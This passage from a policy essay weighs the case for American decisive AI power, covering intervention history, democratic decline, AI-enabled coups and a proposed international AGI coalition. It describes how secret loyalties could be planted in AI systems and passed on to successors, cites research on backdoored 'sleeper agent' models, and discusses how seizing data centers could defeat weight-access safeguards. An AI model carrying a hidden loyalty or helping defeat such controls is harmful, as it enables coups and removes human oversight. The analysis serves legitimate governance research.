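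The rate therefore rose by around 40% once America's main rival had gone, although Kushi and Toft think fewer vital American interests were at stake. The count doesn't separate good interventions from bad ones, and the later period includes the campaigns that stopped the killing in Bosnia and Kosovo. There were also more civil wars to intervene in. But the figures fit the idea that countries use force more when it is less dangerous to them, and are evidence against the idea that a secure America would mostly stay at home.

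If the US used decisive power to spread democracy, it might not succeed. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), examined seventy twentieth-century cases in which one state replaced another's government. They tried to correct for the fact that interveners don't choose their targets at random. Reforms such as sponsoring elections produced democracy only in countries that were already fairly rich, were not deeply divided, and had some experience of representative government. Such reforms are least promising in poor and divided countries, which are the most likely targets.

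West Germany and Japan are the great successes, and both fit this pattern. They had modern economies before the war, relatively homogeneous populations, and earlier periods of parliamentary politics. American officers drafted Japan's constitution in about a week in 1946. The Japanese were free to change it after the occupation ended in 1952, but they kept it for decades. Ikenberry's later *Crisis of the Old Order* describes how the two countries went from enemies to partners and became the second- and third-largest economies in the world. A credible case against American power has to account for both countries.

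The US treated both countries well partly because it needed them against the Soviet Union, but some of the generosity came before that rivalry. Traub, following Ikenberry, notes that Roosevelt's planners had in mind an even more universal order, which the Cold War narrowed into one that depended directly on American arms.

It is also unclear how much AI would improve the odds elsewhere. Superintelligence could probably provide honest judges, good schools and fast economic growth, and that growth would meet one of Downes and Monten's conditions. But another condition is experience of self-government, and people would get little of it if a foreign power's machines ran their courts and police.

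### Does primacy pay?

Supporters who care mainly about Americans could ignore all of this if supremacy made Americans better off. In *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)* (2013), Daniel Drezner examined three ways that being the strongest military power might bring economic benefits.

Drezner found little evidence that military strength attracts private capital by making a country safer for investors. He found some evidence that allies give their protector money or better terms, but mostly from the Cold War, when they feared the Soviet Union. The idea with the best support was that the strongest country keeps the whole world economy stable and profits along with everyone else, but military power played only a secondary part in this. He concluded that people in Washington had exaggerated the gains from primacy. Primacy also has costs. In 1996 Kristol and Kagan wanted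 to add $60–80 billion a year to a defense budget of about $260 billion.

Daniel Egel and colleagues at RAND estimated in 2016 that if the US cut its overseas security commitments in half, the lost trade would reduce its national income by about $490 billion a year, more than three times what it would save. Such estimates depend on whether alliances increase trade or friendly countries are just more likely both to form alliances and to trade. They also measure the value of commitments that allies welcome, so they support alliances more than American supremacy.

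Neither estimate covers decisive power, which could be profitable in ways that primacy never was, because a country nobody could resist could demand tribute. But if superintelligence made Americans enormously rich anyway, they would have little use for other people's money. They would then value decisive power most for safety from attack, and Drezner did not try to estimate what that safety is worth in money.

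### What people abroad think

If America's leadership depends partly on consent, it matters whether people in other countries still consent. In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The US did better than China, as in other polls, but most people didn't trust it. The EU came first even though the leading AI companies are American and Chinese, perhaps because it had passed an AI law, or because people don't see it as a threat.

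In another Pew survey that year, 59% of Canadians and 68% of Mexicans named the US as the greatest threat to their country. Canadians also named the US more often than any other country as their most important ally. Both answers are what one would expect from people with a powerful protector they can't control. In a poll that the European Council on Foreign Relations published in January 2026, only 16% of EU citizens considered the US an ally.

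These opinions are partly about Donald Trump, and they could improve. In twelve countries that Pew surveyed in both 2020 and 2021, the median share with a favorable view of the US rose from 34% to 62% after Joe Biden replaced him. Supporters could take this as evidence that the damage is temporary, but republicans would also predict the change, since people subject to someone else's power have good reason to care how that person is inclined to use it.

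None of these surveys asked whether one country should have decisive power, and someone who distrusts the US may still prefer it to the alternatives.

### When power costs nothing to use

All the evidence so far comes from a world in which the US lost lives and money when it used its power, and other people could resist it. More than 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory, and the US had to change its plans despite its military superiority. Mateusz is right that the ability to impose values on other countries without unacceptable moral harm would have no historical precedent. We have to guess what the US would do if it no longer faced such losses or resistance.

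The pessimistic guess follows from Kant's argument about republics. He expected them to be peaceful because the citizens who vote for a war also have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. A king can start one as if it were a "pleasure party", since he gives up none of his banquets or hunting. If machines did the fighting and the cost was trivial, American voters would be like Kant's king, with no selfish reason to object to a war, and they might not even notice it.

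Being able to use force without losing soldiers would also encourage the wrong wars. A government that expects to lose thousands of soldiers in an intervention will usually attempt only those it thinks are very important. If it expects to lose none, it can add all the interventions it thinks would do a little good, but a small mistake about the facts is enough to make these harmful.

But limits on American power have caused harm too. The US backed dictators and coups during the Cold War largely because it was afraid of losing countries to the Soviet Union, and a country with nothing to fear would have less reason to do so. In a 2004 study of sub-Saharan Africa, Thad Dunning found that foreign aid was associated with slightly more democracy only after the Cold War, when donors could credibly threaten to cut off rulers who refused to reform. A country with precise weapons and perfect intelligence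 could also arrest a tyrant instead of bombing the city he lives in.

Both guesses have some support from the years after 1991. With the Soviet Union gone, the US became less willing to prop up friendly dictators and more willing to send its forces abroad. Decisive power might strengthen both tendencies, making the US a master with better motives that interferes more often.

Rwanda is the hardest case for critics of American power. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and the US soon withdrew from Somalia. The following spring, it stood by while killers in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. The US might well have stopped them if intervening had carried no risk, and few of the victims would probably have objected to American domination. But Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN force there, thought that 5,000 well-equipped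 troops could have prevented most of the killing. The US had such troops in 1994 and could have sent them without having power over every other country.

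## How power abroad could become unchecked power at home

Soldiers and voters have limited what the US does abroad because the government has needed them. Governments have also needed people's cooperation at home and have often failed without it.

In March 1920 soldiers backing the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp took over Berlin, and Germany's elected government fled. The army's commanders would not fight the rebels. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp had enough soldiers to take the capital but couldn't govern without the help of officials and workers, and he gave up after four days.

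### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear that AI would free dictators from depending on people who can refuse orders. The same could happen in a democracy. An elected government also needs soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, and it is more careful about what it orders if it expects them to refuse. AI could do their work, and it won't refuse unless somebody has built it to.

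An illegal order is more likely to succeed if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and exposing the plan. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI reduces the number to ten, the chance rises to about 90%. Real people influence each other, so both obedience and refusal spread, and many plots could survive a few refusals. But it is still much easier to find ten loyal people than 1,000.

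Governments that live on oil money need less tax from their citizens, so they offer some evidence about whether depending on taxpayers keeps a government democratic. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries and found that those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that becoming dependent on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one. So a government that stops needing taxes does not automatically become a dictatorship. But Norway's government still needed soldiers, judges and clerks, and AI might replace them.

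This could happen without anyone planning it. A police department might buy drones because they are cheaper than officers, and a tax agency might automate its audits because the software makes fewer mistakes. Each purchase could be sensible, yet together they could remove most of the people who might have refused an order. That hasn't happened yet. As of December 2026, the US has more than a million people on active military duty and could not fight a war or police a city without people.

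### Why success could undermine democracy

Katzke and Futerman argue that a successful American project to build superintelligence would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend. People who want to race to build it assume that it could defeat any foreign military. If so, it could also defeat anyone inside the United States. The few people who controlled it, whether they ran a company, the project or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over all other Americans. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on those few people being well-meaning and competent.

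Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles would take time and public debate, but a race encourages speed and secrecy. They also doubt that any institution could restrain something so powerful, in which case the best available outcome might be a benevolent despotism.

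The argument may understate the danger, since ruling Americans could take much less power than ruling the world. The US government already has records on its citizens, legal authority over them, and forces throughout the country. No group of citizens has nuclear weapons to deter it. AI too weak to disarm China might therefore be strong enough to keep a president in office illegally.

The argument's weakest step is the assumption that only a few people would control the AI. The American military could already crush any group of citizens, yet the US isn't a military dictatorship, partly because no small group can make the whole military do what it wants. A small group might likewise be unable to control a superintelligence that needed approval from several independent institutions before it would act. Supporters of a US-led project could accept the warning and build such safeguards, though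 they would have to do it in the middle of a race.

### Three ways AI could enable a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a small group could come to control AI on its own. They define an AI-enabled coup as a seizure of power that relies on AI instead of the cooperation of many people. The group might be generals or company executives, but it could also be an elected president and a few advisers who want to escape the limits on their power.

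"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers. The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the chain of command, and so ultimately obey the head of government. This might look like ordinary modernization until the leader gave an order that human officers would have refused.

The second danger is a concealed loyalty. Someone who helps build an AI might secretly make it serve them, and the army or the civil service might then adopt it without knowing. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. There is some evidence that such a loyalty would be hard to remove. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to misbehave when given a particular cue, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behavior. The models were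 much weaker than today's, and the researchers already knew what was hidden in them.

The third is exclusive access to the best systems. If one group had far better AI than everyone else, it could plan better than its opponents and learn what they were doing, while courts, legislators and journalists had nothing comparable to help them notice or respond.

These dangers are worse together. For example, a group with exclusive access could more easily keep an AI's loyalty secret, because fewer outsiders could examine the AI.

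Nobody has ever carried out such a coup, so all of this is a prediction from how the technology might work. An attempt could fail if the conspirators distrusted each other, a rival agency found the hidden loyalty, or the AI refused. Competition also reduces the risk, because several American companies now have models of similar strength. None has exclusive access to the best AI, and each could use its own models to look for problems in the others'.

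A national project could end that competition. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading American labs will "voluntarily" merge into a government effort, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. A single project would be easier to defend against spies, as he argues, but it would also put the country's best AI in the hands of one organization.

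### Two hundred years of checks and balances

Aschenbrenner knows that someone has to control this power, and he thinks the government is the best choice. His is "simply a Burkean argument", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who trusted institutions that had lasted over clever new designs. American laws, courts and constitutional limits have survived for centuries, while the special arrangements AI companies made for governing themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". (He presumably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.)

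He also points out that the US military could already kill almost every American civilian or seize power. The country deals with that danger through a single chain of command under an elected president, not by letting private companies have their own nuclear arsenals. If private companies built superintelligence, he writes, a chief executive might be able to overthrow the government.

Aschenbrenner is right that a company would be a worse sole ruler than a government. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can impeach one, but neither can replace the head of a private company. This doesn't show that a government with superintelligence would be safe, and his own reasons should worry him. He lists generals who refuse illegal orders as a check on government. But in a footnote, he says a chief executive wouldn't need the company's employees to cooperate in a coup, because AI would have replaced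 most of them by then. A president might not need the generals to cooperate either, for the same reason.

Checks on American presidents have sometimes depended on officials refusing to cooperate. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official fired the prosecutor, but the resignations caused such outrage that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office the next year. In January 2021 President Trump considered appointing an acting attorney general who would support his false claims of election fraud. He backed down after senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign together.

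Courts need cooperation too. In *The Federalist* No. 78, Alexander Hamilton wrote that judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and depend on the executive to carry out their decisions. If a judge orders the government to release a prisoner, somebody else still has to unlock the cell. Elections also need people to count the votes, and if an incumbent loses and refuses to leave office, they need officials to stop obeying him.

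Nuclear weapons are a weaker precedent than they seem. An American president can legally order a nuclear attack without anyone's consent, but the attack depends on officers carrying out the order. James Schlesinger, Nixon's last defense secretary, said that in Nixon's final days he had told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. More importantly, a nuclear weapon is almost useless for governing, while AI could be useful for every part of it. A nuclear weapon can't arrest a journalist or collect taxes, so a president who had nuclear weapons and wanted to become a dictator would still need the cooperation of thousands of people.

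On the other hand, people don't reliably refuse abusive orders. In 1942 soldiers and officials forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal. An AI built to follow the Constitution might have refused where nearly everyone obeyed. AI could also help courts and legislators catch abuses they would otherwise miss. But somebody would have to decide what the AI refused to do, and the people in charge of the government would have the strongest reasons to keep that decision for themselves.

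### How often rich democracies fail

In the earlier comparison with Chinese dominance, *q* was the chance that a dominant US would turn autocratic. Historical evidence gives two very different estimates of *q*.

The low estimate comes from how rarely rich democracies have failed. Daniel Treisman argued in *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023) that recent declines in democracy were not historically unusual, and that breakdown has been very rare in rich, long-standing democracies. In 1997, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that 32 democracies had spent a total of 736 years with average incomes above Argentina's 1975 level, and none had collapsed during that time, while 39 of 69 poorer democracies had.

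The risk could be small but above zero and still produce no failures in 736 years. If it were 0.4% a year, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.996⁷³⁶, or about 5%, so the true figure was probably lower. A risk of 0.4% a year would add up to about 8% over twenty years and 18% over fifty. But the record is no longer perfect. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy, stopped counting Hungary as a democracy in 2018, when Hungary was much richer than Argentina had been.

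The high estimate is based only on democracies that have already begun to decline. *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) counted 59 substantial declines since 1993, of which 36 (61%) ended in the breakdown of democracy. Most of these countries were poorer than the US and had been democratic for much less time, so 61% is probably too high for the US. Whether the US belongs in this group at all depends on how far its democracy has declined.

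### What the 2026 ratings say about the US

V-Dem's 2026 report moved the US from "liberal democracy" down to "electoral democracy", a category for countries with free elections but weaker checks on the government. The US score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by about a quarter in one year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st. Washington-based Freedom House recorded a much smaller drop, from 84 points out of 100 to 81, and still rated the country "Free".

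Much of the disagreement between V-Dem and Freedom House comes from what they measure. V-Dem asks several experts on each country questions such as whether the government obeys the courts, and uses a statistical model to correct for some experts being harsher than others. Its index partly multiplies the quality of elections by the strength of civil liberties and checks on the executive, so a large loss in one reduces the value of the other. Freedom House's analysts give each country up to four points on each of 25 questions, and its advisers review the scores. Fifteen of the questions are about civil liberties, including religious freedom and property rights. A president who ignored Congress could therefore sharply lower the country's V-Dem score but take only a few points off its Freedom House score.

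Both ratings rely on judgment. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at things that can be counted, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They found little evidence that democracy had declined around the world over the previous decade, and suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. Researchers at V-Dem replied that such counts miss subtler damage, and that they could find no good evidence of growing pessimism. Both could be partly right. An expert on American politics who reads alarming news every day may give lower scores than the facts justify, but a count of lost elections wouldn't show that a judge was too frightened to rule against the government.

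The November 2026 elections were a good sign for American democracy by Little and Meng's standard, because a government that had taken control of elections would not have lost so badly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the opposition Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships.

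But winning an election doesn't by itself restrain a president. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, written before the vote, describes an administration that has denied Congress's authority to limit its power over the military, or refused to follow Congress's directions. Congress can't make a disobedient executive comply with a law, so it has to cut off money, investigate or impeach. Cutting off money works because the government must pay soldiers and contractors, so this check too would weaken if the government needed fewer of them.

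### What this means for *q*

The historical evidence could support a *q* anywhere from under 10% to about 60%. Under the values assumed in the earlier example, American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance throughout that range. But it would be better than a peaceful balance of power only if *q* were below about 29%, so the historical evidence doesn't settle that comparison.

The past may also be a bad guide, because every figure in it comes from countries whose rulers needed other people's cooperation, and AI may remove that need. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it will. If *q* is 60% when it does and 10% when it doesn't, the overall figure is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. These numbers are guesses, but even someone who thinks American democracy is very secure today could reasonably end up above 29%.

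AI could also help autocracies last much longer than they used to. Nord and colleagues (2025), in *When Autocratization Is Reversed*, found that 73% of declines in democracy in the last thirty years were reversed, usually restoring democracy to its earlier level or better. This is encouraging, but less so for a world with powerful AI, because countries recovered through protests, elections and defections that a ruler with AI might be able to prevent.

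A supporter of American dominance could reasonably give two reasons why *q* could be lower. First, leaders often use foreign threats to justify emergency powers, and a dominant US would face fewer threats, though leaders can also invent them. Second, superintelligence might make Americans rich enough to have little reason to support an extremist.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic fought over whether the company could limit the military's use of its model, Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control, two uses that matter a great deal for power at home. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful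 uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On February 24, 2026, defense secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

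Anthropic shared Amodei's worry that existing law doesn't rule out mass surveillance with AI, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from it. Anthropic also thought Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill. The company did not claim the Pentagon had to buy from it, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon's case was about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, when that power belonged to an elected president. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might stop working during an operation. Its negotiator said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company mid-operation to ask for an exception to its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, adds that a company may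 criticize the government and turn down its business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates dangerous uncertainty. Anthropic's supporters shouldn't dismiss the democratic argument that nobody elected Amodei and that people who disliked Anthropic's limits could not vote to change them.

Two federal courts have disagreed about the result. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge each designation separately. On August 27, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. The limits were only contract terms. Once the military had a copy of Claude, the company could not see how anyone used it, change it or shut it down. Lin also noted that the Pentagon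 had kept negotiating. On March 4, the day after it formally designated Anthropic a threat, its negotiator wrote that "we are very close here".

On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under the other law. They stressed that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had described one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with an ordinary commercial version that the company worked promptly to fix. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's worry that a defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not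 to punish an American company for openly building in safety restrictions.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different laws. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that one law requires the government to show a hostile motive, while the other, as the majority reads it, requires only a reasonable fear that the product won't work as needed.

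In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials who had served under presidents of both parties supported the request. They warned that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favor, and would discourage developers from adding safeguards. On November 18, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

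### Who sets the limits?

The case won't settle what the government may do with AI, whichever way it ends. Even Lin accepted in the ruling that the Pentagon can buy AI from whomever it likes. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A company's refusal can draw attention to a problem and cause some delay, but it is a weak check if a competitor will agree.

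The limits also protected only some people. Anthropic banned mass surveillance *of Americans*, but its terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

The D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning is more worrying for people who hope that AI could replace a soldier's conscience. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence that would refuse its operators' orders if they violated the Constitution. The majority treated the risk that an AI would refuse orders as a reason to exclude it from the military. It was considering lawful uses, so the Pentagon could still buy an AI that refused only illegal orders. But somebody has to decide, often within seconds, whether an order is legal. If the AI must accept the government's answer, it can't stop the government from breaking the law.

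Congress could settle the matter and has begun to try. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Democrats then blocked the Senate's version of the bill in July to protest the war with Iran. A 2023 Pentagon directive already requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Pentagon can rewrite it.

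Keeping a person involved may not be enough. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing in September that an approval button doesn't demonstrate control. In Ukraine, AI has shortened some decisions from hours to minutes. A person who has to approve one target after another, without the time or information to question any of them, is unlikely to refuse.

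### Does power change the people who hold it?

Choosing trustworthy leaders, as a supporter of American dominance might propose, would be less reassuring if power made trustworthy people worse. It is hard to tell from history whether power does this, because people who win power differ from everyone else to begin with. Experiments can avoid this problem by giving power to people at random.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan and colleagues (2015) paid volunteers to play a game in which leaders divided money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose options that benefited the group, or ones that paid themselves more but left the group as a whole with less. The researchers gave some leaders more followers than others, and some more freedom to choose. In the first experiment, with 478 people, both kinds of power independently made leaders more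 likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

A second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over repeated decisions. People who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. The effect was strongest in leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone, though this result comes from only a subgroup of the 240 and needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

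Other well-known results have held up badly. Galinsky and colleagues (2006), in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, asked some people to remember having power over somebody and others to remember somebody having power over them, then asked everyone to draw a letter E on their own forehead. In the first group, 33% drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backward to anyone facing them, compared with 12% in the second. This seemed to show that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view, but the experiment had only 57 participants. The Many Labs 3 project (2016) repeated a related experiment from the same paper with more than 3,000 people and found practically no effect.

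There is little reason to believe that merely feeling powerful makes people selfish, and somewhat better evidence that people take more for themselves when they actually have the power to do so. The games involved small sums and lasted an hour or two, and no experiment can show what decisive power would do to a president over several years. But if honest volunteers became selfish over a few dollars, it would be unwise to rely on a president's honesty as the only check.

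## Sharing or limiting the power

If other governments shared control of the AI, or if nobody gained decisive power, the world wouldn't have to rely only on a president's honesty. Supporters of an American lead want time to make AI safe, a way to stop dangerous technology from spreading, and protection against a dictator gaining decisive power first. Several proposals are meant to keep some of these benefits without leaving one government unchecked.

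### A coalition with an American majority

Will MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal. Nine countries would found a joint project to build AGI and then superintelligence. Five (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply things essential to chipmaking. Other countries could join later, including China. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

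Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as the companies could otherwise afford. It would then be far enough ahead to pause for a few months at a dangerous moment, which is the main safety benefit that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want from an American lead.

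Countries would get votes according to how much they invest. The US would have 52% of the votes, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries "in good standing" 10%. New members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy non-voting shares.

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the US would hold, so it could make them even if every other country objected. Forethought wants the US to "call the shots day to day", partly because it might not join otherwise. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These include the limits on how the AI may behave, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI).

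The US couldn't make a major decision alone. Suppose it wanted the AI to obey the American president. It would need the support of at least five other founders and another 14.7% of the votes in total. If the other founders had equal shares, five of them would add about 9.4%, so the US would need a further 5.3% from other members. Any four founders could stop the change by refusing. The US could block any decision itself, since all the other members together would have only 48% of the votes.

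The details could undo this. Enforcing the project's rules is itself a major decision, so the US could veto any penalty for its own violations. The US could also reach two-thirds by itself if members count only the votes that someone holds. Before anyone bought the 23%, it would have at least 52 of those 77 votes, or 67.5%. Only the founders' test would then stop it from making major decisions alone, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves that test out. This is easy to fix, but few people would notice a clause like this.

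### Would the limits survive a seizure?

MacAskill proposes safeguards to back up the votes. Half of the project's data centers would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have kill switches for the data centers. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and split them up, so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed.

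Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to control access to the weights. In its simplest form, the secret is a number, marked by the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Two people each get one other point on the line. Together they can draw the line and read off the number, but neither can learn anything alone, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A more complicated curve takes six points to draw, so if each of the nine founders had one point on it, any six could unlock the weights and any five would learn nothing.

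Suppose an American president sent troops to seize the data centers on American soil. If the weights were in storage, the president would have the chips but only a ninth of the key. But a model has to be unlocked to run, and its weights are then in the memory of the machines running it. Special hardware might keep them secret even from someone with physical access to the machines, but American engineers would have plenty of time to try to defeat its protections. So seizing a data center while the AI was running there might give the US a usable copy.

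The other founders would have to use their kill switches quickly, and hope nobody had disabled them. They might hesitate if their own hospitals and power grids relied on the AI. A switch that any founder can use also lets one small country threaten to shut everything down. Forethought admits the US plausibly wouldn't accept the switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. After a seizure, the US would still have its own chips, which might be enough.

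The other founders could also stop selling the US the machines that make chips. This threat is serious today because nobody can replace the Dutch company ASML, but a country with superintelligence might learn to build the machines itself. The AI could be a better safeguard. The draft treaty would bar it from being loyal to any one country or person, so it might refuse to help with the seizure, at least until someone with the weights retrained it.

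All these limits are strongest while the US still needs something from its partners, and weakest once the project has succeeded. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) had already asked what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it was hugely powerful. MacAskill's design only partly answers this, but it would make a seizure of power much harder to hide. A president could gain control of a purely American project through a series of quiet appointments, but to gain control of the coalition's project he would have to break a treaty with eight allies and send in troops.

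### Are several democracies safer than one?

MacAskill defended the coalition in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, 2026). He said that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian while superintelligence arrives, but that as few as five are unlikely to all do so.

One of the earlier guesses for *q*, the chance that a dominant US turns autocratic, was 35%. If five countries each had an independent 35% chance of turning autocratic, the chance that all five would do so is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%.

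But the five democracies probably wouldn't fail independently. The 35% was an average of two equally likely cases: 60% if AI removes rulers' need for other people's cooperation, and 10% if it doesn't. If AI removes that need in one rich democracy, it will probably remove it in all of them. The chance that all five fail is then 0.5 × 0.6⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 3.9%. This is more than seven times the chance if the failures were independent, but still low.

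The bigger problem is that one surviving democracy wouldn't be enough, because under MacAskill's rule for major decisions, it takes four founders to block an autocratic US. On the same assumptions, there is about an 18% chance that the US and at least five of the other eight founders turn autocratic. If they worked together, they could probably do what they liked with the project. So the coalition would roughly halve the 35% risk, which is valuable, but much less so than a reduction to 0.5%.

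The true figure could be lower, since autocrats often distrust each other. MacAskill also argues that membership would make each country safer, because every founder would want an AI that refuses to help with a coup in any of them. But an autocratic US could pressure allies that rely on it for defense. The 1930s are somewhat encouraging, because although Germany and Japan came under authoritarian rule, the five English-speaking founders stayed democratic, as did the Netherlands until Germany invaded it.

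### The people left out

The nine founders have about 9% of the world's population. Someone who objects to American dominance because most people have no say in it could make nearly the same objection to the coalition.

Forethought accepts that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. MacAskill replies that it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any real influence. The US probably wouldn't accept less control, and Forethought warns that pushing for global democracy could lead the US to build AGI alone.

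Countries outside the project that agreed not to train advanced models themselves could buy cheap access to the project's AI and trade in its products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. The countries would also get a share of the 10% set aside for those in good standing, half of it split equally between countries and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, Brazil would get about 0.16% of the project, and the American share per person would be about 200 times Brazil's. Countries that refused the terms would be cut out of all trade related to AI.

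The reply about feasibility is a good reason to prefer the coalition to an American project, but it doesn't make the coalition fair to Brazilians. The reply also depends on a guess about what Washington would accept. MacAskill thinks countries in the chip supply chain could bargain their way into the coalition by threatening to withhold supplies. If they have that much leverage, they might also get better terms for everyone else. And if feasibility were all that mattered, an American refusal to share anything would justify a purely American project.

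MacAskill's best answer to the Brazilian may be that the arrangement is temporary. The members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought expects that people will design a better world government once they have AGI to help them. Votes would stay fixed until then, because a country could otherwise gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

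Intelsat, the organization on which MacAskill based his plan, is a precedent for replacing a temporary arrangement with a fairer one. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how countries founded it to build and own a global network of communications satellites. The US began in 1964 with about 61% of the votes and accepted a smaller share under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. But the US still needed its partners, because a satellite network is of little use unless other countries agree to connect to it. If the coalition had decisive power by the time of the negotiations, it wouldn't need Brazil's cooperation in the same way.

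### Several American projects

MacAskill is confident only that a coalition would be better than a single American government project. He told 80,000 Hours that he is agnostic about whether a coalition would be better than regulated private companies. He has also become more hesitant about the idea, because he now thinks an intelligence explosion may be less dramatic and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

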